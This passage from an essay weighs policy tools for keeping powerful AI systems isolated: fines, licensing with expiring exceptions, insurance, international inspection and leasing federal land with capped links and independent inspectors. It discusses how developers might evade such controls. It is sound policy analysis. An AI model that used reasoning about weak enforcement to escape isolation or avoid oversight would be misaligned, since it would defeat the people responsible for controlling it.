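A law that relies on fines has to make breaking it unprofitable. If isolation costs a developer $1.7 billion a year and inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed $6.8 billion for each year of the breach. For isolated deployment, where billions of dollars of revenue a month are at stake, the fine would have to be larger than most legislatures would accept. Prison sentences might deter managers more, but prosecutors would have to prove who approved the connection.

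Licensing handles gradual exceptions better, because the regulator can require approval before any new connection opens. It could also give each exception an end date, so that the operator has to justify keeping it rather than the inspector having to justify removing it. An AI regulator should not also have to promote the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It would need enough technical staff to calculate for itself what a training run requires.

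Insurance has a mixed record with new technology. When commercial nuclear power began, American insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million, and in 1957 Congress promised another $500 million of public money. Insurers would have even less evidence for estimating losses from AI, and a developer that can lose no more than its own value has little reason to buy cover for a larger disaster. Insurers could still be useful for thefts and ordinary break-ins, where losses are easier to estimate and an insurer with money at risk has a reason to inspect the site.

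None of these national measures constrains a foreign rival. An international agreement could if governments allowed inspections, but they might refuse to admit foreigners to military bases. The United States did let international inspectors monitor the Army's destruction of its chemical weapons at Blue Grass, which finished in 2023, under a treaty it had joined in 1997. This precedent is encouraging, but the United States had already decided to give up those weapons, and it would probably be less welcoming to inspectors at a site it considered vital.

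State ownership removes the customers and investors, but it leaves the government free to misuse the isolated system. A more modest option is to lease federal land to a company that would own the data centre. The lease could require a capped link, a list of exceptions and inspectors who answer to neither party. Developers could avoid these terms by building elsewhere, so the government would have to offer something in return, such as lower rent or a faster permit. The Army is taking proposals for its nine bases until 18 January 2027. It could ask bidders to quote one price with isolation and one without, to find out what isolation is worth to them.
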